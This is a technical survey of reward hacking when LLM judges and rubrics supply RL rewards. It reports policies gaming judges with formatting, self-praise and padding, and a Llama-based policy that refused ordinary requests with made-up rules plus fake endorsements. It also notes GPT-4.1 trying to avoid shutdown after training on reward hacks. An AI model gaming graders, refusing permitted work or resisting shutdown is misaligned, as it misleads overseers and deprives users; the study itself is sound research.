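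$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length, flattery or claims of having checked the answer. Reward hacking means that the average $B$ rises during training.

Suppose training raises real quality from 0.40 to 0.45 and the judge's average bias from 0.02 to 0.17. The judge's score then rises by 0.20, from 0.42 to 0.62, which is four times the real gain. If the policy has learned to write long, self-assured answers, it will write them for new prompts too, so the held-out score will rise by about as much. Similar curves for training and held-out prompts are evidence against memorisation, but they don't show how much of the rise comes from quality and how much from bias.

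Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their held-out results, and it affects their comparison with other models even more. Their 8-billion-parameter policy's score rose from about 2.6 to 7.1 out of 10, close to GPT-OSS-120B's score and above those of several larger models. But GPT-OSS-120B had written the rubrics, the judge was a smaller model from the same family, and the policy had trained on that judge's scores. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the policy gives better scientific answers than the larger models it outscored.

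The training judge is also a poor guide to when training should stop. In all four main runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint. A developer who relied on this reward would nearly always conclude that more training was better.

### Preference leakage

A final judge can be biased even if it never supplied a reward. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) studied judges related to the model that wrote a policy's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged head-to-head comparisons between the fine-tuned models.

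Their preference leakage score measures how much two teachers favour their own students:

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{WR(i,i) - AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right]$$

$WR(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives student $i$, and $AVG(i,j)$ is the average of $WR(i,i)$ and $WR(i,j)$. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% on two chat benchmarks. You would get this score if each student won about 62% of contests judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other.

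The scores for all pairs that included Gemini were between 16.4% and 27.9%, while those for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama were −0.1% and 1.7%. GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased, because the score only compares one judge with another. If both like the same style, each will favour the other's student as much as its own. A judge from a different model family may therefore be less independent than it looks.

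Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Relation between judge and source of training data | Average preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Source had trained on the judge's answers, then answered different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
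| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Passing the preferences through an intermediate model hardly reduced the bias. The low score in the last row may be partly due to the older judges, which may be noisier.

Li and colleagues didn't test GRPO. Their closest experiment used direct preference optimisation, where the large models chose between pairs of answers instead of writing answers for another model to copy. The score was 5.2%. A judge-based reward also passes on preferences rather than text, so 5.2% is probably the better guide to a short run. A long GRPO run applies the judge's preferences at every step and could produce a stronger effect. Fine-tuning the policy on a large model's answers first would recreate the conditions that produced the 23.6% result.

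The judges were mostly no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, so asking a judge whether it knows the writer won't reveal the problem. A small text classifier, however, was right 82.4% of the time about which of three students had written an answer. In a later test, removing stylistic features from the answers reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style causes much of the bias.

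Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled comparisons. They measured how much more often a judge wrongly chose a related student than wrongly rejected one. Changing the judge's prompt left this gap about the same (17.8 before and 18.3 after), and step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. The best method reduced it to 7.3 by correcting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set.

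### The same circle in search evaluation

Search researchers face the same problem. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, from the University of New Hampshire, warns that developers use language-model judges to rank documents or filter training data, then use similar judges to compare the finished systems. Its example of this circularity is BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, which gets a perfect score if you define the relevant documents as its top 20 results.

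According to the article, using a judge inside a search system improves the system, and human assessors confirm the gain. But comparisons between systems become unreliable, because a system can rise in the ranking by matching the judge more closely. Using several judges, or judges from other model families, doesn't solve this permanently, since developers can train against those too. The article proposes collecting new human judgments in every evaluation cycle.

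That argument is strong for public leaderboards, which many developers optimise for over several years. A single developer with a second judge that has never influenced training is in a better position, but this advantage shrinks each time the developer uses that judge's scores to decide what to train next.

### What Amazon's contract test shows

Amazon's contract-review post of April 2026, reprinted by HKU SPACE, reports that the tuned model scored 4.33 out of 5 but doesn't name the judge that gave the score. It could have been GPT OSS 120B, the judge used in training, so the test may be less independent than it looks.

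AWS also evaluated the tuned models with a modified judge prompt, "aligned but not identical" to the training version, and reports that performance "remained strong". It concludes that the models learned general patterns of quality instead of overfitting to specific criteria.

The test is some evidence that the gain doesn't depend on the exact wording of the judge's instructions. But the post gives no figures for it, so it's unclear how much of the gain survived. A new prompt also changes only part of the judge's bias. If the underlying model was the same and gave higher scores to long, formal recommendations, it would probably still do so. A judge whose prompt is aligned with the old one may also miss the same faults, such as a recommendation's failure to mention a serious risk elsewhere in the contract.

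AWS could have run a stronger test, because its dataset included comments by legal experts. It could have counted how many of the experts' concerns the policy found in unseen contracts, or had lawyers choose between comments without knowing which model wrote them. The post recommends comparing several judges and having people review samples, but reports no results from either. The only result that didn't depend on a judge came from a check of the output format, where the tuned model tied with a version trained only by supervised fine-tuning.

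AWS also advises developers to make the reward mirror the measures they will use in production. It makes sense for both to target the same qualities, since training for the wrong ones would be wasteful, but the final measurement still needs a different evaluator. The Claude models in the comparison had not been trained on this judge's scores, so they were at a disadvantage if the final judge scored answers similarly.

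### Final tests that the judge does not control

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, had a more independent test available. Their judge grades agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They used its scores as the GRPO reward, then measured success with the rules of OSWorld, a benchmark in which programs check whether the agent completed each task. They applied both measures to the training rollouts as well, and did the same for two rival judges. The table shows how pass rates changed over 75 steps, in percentage points:

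| Training reward | Rise according to the training reward | Rise according to OSWorld's rules | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Measured by the rules, CUAJudge produced about the same improvement as OS-Themis. It would have looked like the best choice by a wide margin if each training reward had also been the final test.

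On separate test tasks, policies trained with SeekJudge had an average success rate 3.3 points higher (about 2.9 standard errors) than those trained on the rules, across two models and three types of application. The rules are imperfect, as is any test of this kind, but their mistakes have a different source from the judge's, so a policy that has learned to get high scores from the judge will not automatically do well under the rules.

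Wan and colleagues also checked whether test information had reached the judge. They kept benchmark tasks out of its training data and tuned its prompts on separate examples. Test information could still have leaked through the small statistical model that combines seven ratings into one score, because they had fitted it on the same three benchmarks they used to test the judge. They refitted it so that it never scored a case it had trained on. The judge's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, changed from 76.6, 74.2 and 85.1 to 75.9, 75.8 and 84.6, so this leak had little effect.

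For reinforcement learning, they fitted another version on about 1,000 rollouts labelled by OSWorld's rules, so the reward contained some information about the final test. They repeated one experiment, on presentation software, using the version fitted without those rollouts. Test success fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still above the 30.4% achieved by the policy trained on the rules. The drop is close to the normal variation between runs.

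Many open-ended tasks have no such rules, so the final evaluator may have to be another language model. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), the policy rewrites questions as search queries. Its reward combines a measure of the search results with a judge's rubric score. A frozen model then answers each question from the passages the search returns.

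For the final test, two judges from other model families rated these answers from 1 to 10. They had the question and the correct answer but not the training rubric. Adding the rubric to the training reward raised the average rating, rescaled to a maximum of 1, from 0.743 to as much as 0.755 with three passages, and from 0.753 to as much as 0.762 with ten. These gains are small, about a tenth of a point on the original scale, but both judges rated the rubric-trained versions higher at all three rubric weights.

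Another advantage of the setup is that the policy writes only the query, so its style can't influence the judges' scores. It is less clear how independent the two judges were. Bansal and colleagues cite an average disagreement of about 0.12 as evidence that they scored independently, but Mistral-7B gave much higher marks than the other judge (0.85 against 0.64 in one condition), and that constant gap alone accounts for about 0.11 of the disagreement.

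### A checklist for separating the stages

1. Divide the material into training, validation and final sets before writing rubrics. Split it by source document or customer, so that two questions about the same document can't end up in different sets.
2. Build the policy's prompt from a short list of permitted fields. Store rubrics, reference answers and judge logs where its tools can't reach them.
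3. Before the full run, search a sample of prompts, tool results and error messages for text from the reference answers.
4. Keep a record of which models wrote the example answers, reference answers and rubrics, and which one supplied the rewards. Avoid their families when choosing a final judge.
5. Use the validation set and a second judge to choose checkpoints and settings. The stronger judge that Yang and colleagues ran every 20 steps could do this job, but its score for the chosen checkpoint would no longer be an independent final result.
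6. For the final test, prefer a program that checks the outcome or experts who don't know which model wrote each answer. If neither is practical, use judges from unrelated families, with the reference answer but without the training rubric, and check a sample of their verdicts against human ones.
7. Score the original model and any competitors in the same way, with the same number of attempts per prompt.
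8. Run the final test once. If its result leads to another round of training, move that set to validation and collect a new one.

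## How a policy learns to exploit a fixed judge's errors

An independent test can reveal that a judge's score has risen faster than the quality of the answers. Ordinary training tends to cause this gap because GRPO uses only the total score. It can't separate quality from the judge's bias or random noise, so it reinforces whatever makes one rollout score higher than another. If exploiting the bias is easier than improving the answers, the part of the score that comes from bias will usually grow faster than the part that comes from quality.

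The dosage criterion in the earlier medical rubric is worth 3/14 of the reward. A policy that can state the correct limit for one drug in five can earn this credit with correct answers on a fifth of such prompts, and it would have to learn many separate facts to do better. If the judge also passes answers that say only "do not exceed the recommended dose", that stock sentence earns the same credit on every prompt. As soon as some rollouts include it, they outscore similar rollouts without it, and GRPO makes the sentence more common, even if the policy has no intention to deceive and no knowledge of how the judge works.

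Random errors by the judge are less dangerous than systematic ones. When the judge passes a criterion purely by chance, nothing in the answer predicts the mistake, so the policy can't learn to cause it again. Random errors slow training, but they don't push it in a consistent direction.

### Over-optimisation of learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before rubric judges became common. Human ratings were too expensive to track true quality through a whole run, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label which answer was better in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a small reward model and measured the results with the large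 one. The score from the large model rose at first and later fell, while the score from the small model kept rising.

For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the large model's score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the trained policy and the original one, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves, and $\beta$ sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the improvement. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had about the same $\alpha$ but a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could be trained further before quality fell.

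Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best scores at almost the same distance from the original model, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model, had much the same effect as stopping the run earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

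They also showed that simple noise can't explain the fall. If true quality $X$ and noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, that is 0.75 points. The score overstates the improvement, but quality still goes up. A fall requires either unusually distributed noise or errors that depend on what the answers contain.

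How much training a reward model can support also depends on the amount of preference data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain over the original policy:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy move further risks over-optimisation without raising the limit. More data raises the limit slowly. Increasing $pM$ from 10,000 to 1 million raises it by about 21%.

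Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The pattern fitted the results closely ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). A general model prompted to act as a judge has no comparable dataset, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. For a fine-tuned judge, though, the formula suggests that collecting more labels of the same kind won't make a much longer run safe.

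### The same rise and fall with rubric judges

Yang and colleagues tested whether rubrics prevent over-optimisation by having the judge check stated criteria instead of predicting what people prefer. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians.

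The two scores rose together at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, by which time the training judge's score had risen to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points over the run.

A second experiment used science rubrics for training and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, for testing. The decline there was much steeper. The table gives the reference judge's scores for three sizes of policy:

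| Policy | Medical, peak | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the decline a little, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to chance. That could explain some of the 3-to-5-point drops in medicine, but hardly the 16-to-22-point drops in science. Meanwhile, on prompts like those in training, GPT-4o-mini gave the policies 93% to 98% of the available reward.

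A constant bias in either judge can't explain these curves. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only too strict, its scores would be lower throughout, but they would not peak and then fall. Its errors could have changed as the policy's style changed, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because late in training the 8B policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all its science answers reached the maximum length.

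GPT-4o-mini's errors were also almost all false positives. During the last 200 steps, it gave the 8B policy false credit on about 40% of the medical criteria and 37% of the science criteria. At step 600, it wrongly rejected no more than 3.1%. This fits the earlier argument that false positives multiply during training while false negatives become rarer.

### How much of the new credit is false

The gap between two judges includes errors that the training judge was already making before the run. To separate these from what the policy is currently learning, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looks only at newly credited criteria, which the training judge passes at one checkpoint but did not pass at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three members of the reference panel reject:

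$$E_t = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, n_c\, f_c}{\sum_c w_c\, n_c}$$

The sums run over every criterion $c$ of every test prompt, and $w_c$ is the criterion's weight. At checkpoint $t$, $n_c$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, and $f_c$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Each is 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer gains credit for three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the one weighted 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as false, which keeps the estimate low.

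Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in medicine and in science, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They computed the rate on 300 test prompts in each field:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

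By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the false share of new credit had risen to about two thirds. Part of this increase might have occurred without any exploitation. The policy met the easy criteria first, so later credit came from harder ones, which a weak judge may grade less accurately. But the policies trained with GPT-OSS-120B also met the easy criteria first, and their exploitation rate stayed flat.

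Using larger policies did not reduce the exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies also scored higher with the reference panel, so they learned more medicine too.

A high exploitation rate doesn't mean that training achieved nothing. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score for the 7B policy rose from 24.6% before training to 37.9% at step 250, then slipped to 36.0% at step 450. HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, gave a similar picture:

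| Training step | Score with GPT-4o-mini as training judge | Score with GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost 1.5 points, about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until step 350 and then levelled off. Each policy comes from a single run, so the 1.5-point loss is less certain than the final gap of almost 4 points between the two policies.

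### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined why the judges gave false credit. They collected 53,447 cases from the four main runs and had GPT-5.4 describe, without mentioning the topic, which requirement the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The medical examples in this table are invented to illustrate them:

| Kind of error | Share of cases | Example criterion | What the credited answer contains |
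|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives the maximum dose for adults and for children | Only the adult dose |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | Tells the patient to stop the drug before surgery | Advice to discuss all medicines with the surgeon |
| Accepting an imprecise match | 29.4% | Warns that the drug can damage the kidneys | A general warning about side effects |

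The most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was passing an answer that met only one of two required conditions, even though the grading prompt included an explicit instruction to fail such answers. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should work better than the instruction, because the judge then has to grade each part.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. These policies produced more and more text that was close enough to the criteria to pass, and the stable proportions suggest that they didn't discover a new way to exploit the judge partway through. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks because the same two language models described and sorted every case.

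### Which biases a policy finds

In an ordinary run, several biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, a training environment that plants one known bias in the reward:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary rubric score. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if not. The size of the bonus, $\alpha$, was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, phrases that offer blessings, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed output format.

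The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical conversations. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias. They dated the onset to the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common in the highest-scoring answers:

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset of exploitation |
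|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |

These step numbers depend on the thresholds for "clearly" and "common". Most vary by fewer than 20 steps across 12 reasonable choices of thresholds, but the onset of the format bias could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

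The odds ratio compares how common a feature is in good and poor answers. If 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. On both datasets, the policy exploited biases with higher ratios sooner.

A likely reason is that GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring rollout. A feature that often appears in good answers is reinforced along with whatever made them good, so the policy produces it and collects the bonus more often. If a feature appears mainly in poor answers, their low quality scores offset some of the bonus. The evidence is limited to six runs, and the highest ratios are barely above 1. The evidence that features typical of good answers spread unusually fast is weaker than the evidence that features typical of poor answers take longer to exploit.

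The policy never exploited blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench. The CHERRL researchers suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's answers, and GRPO can only reinforce what appears in the rollouts. That explanation would match the result in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, where the judge accepted any unboxed answer, but the policy almost always boxed its answers and didn't learn to exploit the error.

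Once exploitation had started, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words in 100% of attempts, the blessing phrases in 98.7% and self-praise in 95%, but the fixed format in only 66%. After exploitation started, the format spread much more slowly than the other features. A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier, but it didn't make the format spread faster afterwards.

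Exploitation also made the policies worse at the tasks they were training for. The next table compares them on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and on HealthBench:

| Policy | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Fixed format | 27.3 | not exploited |
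| Blessing phrases | not exploited | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage on both datasets. A developer who tested a judge with this bias for 300 steps would have seen no sign of the problem. Exploiting particular words or blessing phrases did less damage on HealthBench, where those policies lost most of the gain from normal training but still finished slightly above the untrained model.

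A general benchmark can miss this loss. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. The Arena-Hard judge may have rewarded some of the same features.

CHERRL's bonus is probably larger than most accidental biases, so the experiments can't show how often ordinary judges cause this much damage. The "unbiased" score also comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has biases of its own.

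### An accidental case with a reference answer

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that learned to exploit a formatting bias nobody had planted. The run was one of 16 in a project on teaching models when not to answer. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect.

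The run looked normal for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the policy's judged accuracy jumped from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, and from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA. None of the other 15 runs showed such a jump.

Su then checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of them correct, well below the 95% on the training curve, and Su doesn't explain the difference. The reference answer appeared in 6.7% of the sample, compared with 8.0% before training, and was missing from 85% of the answers that GPT-4o had marked correct. This check can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but SimpleQA answers are usually short names, dates or numbers, so wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap between GPT-4o's marks and the reference matches.

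The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context". To test whether this formatting misled the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to other policies' answers without changing the content. Those policies' judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. Reformatting the exploiting policy's answers in the same way lowered its HotpotQA score by 4 points, perhaps because it disturbed a style that already suited the judge. The test is imperfect because GPT-4o might have corrected some facts while reformatting, and Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference.

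When GPT-4o graded the same SimpleQA answers five times, the share it marked correct stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the answers got the same grade every time. Random error therefore can't explain the result, and training can reinforce a mistake this consistent.

The case also shows that grounding a judge in a reference answer doesn't always protect it. GPT-4o was given the reference answer and only had to compare two short pieces of text. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt that asks whether the answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. The new prompt may be harder to exploit, but only one of the original 16 runs went wrong, so the lack of later failures is weak evidence.

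### When the reference judge falls for it too

A judge that reasons before scoring should be harder to mislead, and the results in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* at first seem to confirm this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, which was also the reference judge. Some of the fine-tuned judges reasoned before scoring, while others scored immediately.

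The policies trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them. Most reached the maximum training reward of 9 while their reference scores fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the decline, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt prevented it. With the rubrics, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as closely as the best reasoning judge did. Its policies still learned to exploit it, so good agreement on ordinary answers evidently didn't protect it against the answers that training produced.

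With reasoning judges, the training and reference scores both climbed. Liu and colleagues then read the answers of the most successful policy, which they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B. It was refusing ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, while earning close to the maximum score. It justified each refusal with a made-up rule and added text that resembled an outside assessment and declared the refusal correct. The researchers found this pattern consistently in more than 100 answers they inspected.

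The judge's prompt already included safeguards, because similar answers had appeared in preliminary experiments. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this specific tactic, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The tactic also worked on a benchmark with different prompts and a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 chose the policy's answers over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It used a related tactic of adding invented requirements that its own answer met. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the outcome depends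 partly on the starting model.

The way the reasoning judges were trained probably explains part of this. They learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and may have picked up its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues left out this imitation step, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as before. But the policies trained with such judges fooled only those judges, and the policies' reference scores stayed low. Imitation can't explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled, because it had no part in training the judges. However, GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, and a judge from another developer might have been harder to fool.

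This result limits what the two-judge method can prove. If the training score rises while the reference score falls, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, something has probably gone wrong. But if both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that both judges share. In this case, reading a few answers would have shown which had happened.

### Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

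A policy that learns to exploit one reward might also become more likely to cheat elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as "highly generalizable". However, the main experiments on this question used coding tests or simple stated metrics instead of rubric judges.

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, an early experiment, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on several datasets that rewarded cheating. The model then cheated 2.6 times as often on datasets it had not trained on.

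In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied coding tasks in which a model can pass the tests without solving the underlying mathematical problem. The model learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task. The same could happen when a developer fine-tunes a policy on another model's answers before training it against a judge, so it makes sense to check those answers for tricks aimed at a grader.

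In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of harmless cheating. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, a summary of the same study, describes 1,073 short dialogues in which an assistant games a stated measure, for example by filling a poor answer with the polite phrases that the user said would earn points. After this training, GPT-4.1 also encouraged users to harm others and tried to avoid being shut down, though the examples contained neither behavior. However, the model learned by copying examples rather than from rewards for its own answers, and Taylor and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

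Reinforcement learning has produced milder results in at least one case. When researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable tests, both models cheated more often on some unfamiliar tasks, especially those similar to the training tasks. But they showed almost no change in tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour.

The experiments with language-model judges provide evidence of a narrower kind of spread, in which the policy repeats the same trick on new questions. Su's policy learned its formatting on HotpotQA and used it on SimpleQA, and the Llama policy carried its false refusals over to the new prompts in Arena-Hard. It is still unknown whether training against a flawed rubric judge also makes a model less trustworthy in unrelated situations.

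## When the judge is accurate but the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also exploit the rubric itself. The judge may grade every criterion correctly and still give the higher reward to a worse answer, because no criterion covers what got worse. Re-grading the same criteria with a stronger judge reveals false credit but not this failure.

### Two verdicts on the same answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in the medical policy they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two judges. Their panel of three frontier models compared the policy's answers to 500 prompts with the original model's, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

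In the comparison without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

The same three models made both comparisons, so differences in the judges' ability can't explain the split. Judge errors may still have caused some of the decline, because GPT-OSS-120B gave some false credit during training. The overall rating fell about twice as far when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge as it did with GPT-OSS-120B. But the better judge didn't remove the problem, since even in science, where the decline was smallest, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

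*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern using the same starting model and collection of medical prompts, but a newer training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained policy on only 3.1% of prompts, and the average answer had grown from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the policy answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and then answered again several times. In a calculus problem, a policy trained on science rubrics correctly found that a force does 2π units of work, then added a "verification" step that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero.

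### Why extra content raises the score

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a clear style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise faults, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule, carried 8.6%. This is understandable, since an expert can list what a good answer should contain but not every way it could go wrong.

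In an invented example, a healthy adult asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for a sprained ankle. One answer says yes, gives the maximum daily dose and recommends rest. A second answer says the same and adds that ibuprofen blocks enzymes involved in inflammation and that paracetamol is an alternative. It also makes the false claim that ibuprofen doesn't interact with blood-pressure medicines.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
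|---|---|---|---|
| Says ibuprofen is suitable | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gives the maximum daily dose | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recommends rest | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains how ibuprofen works | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Names an alternative | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't recommend exceeding the dose | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 20 |

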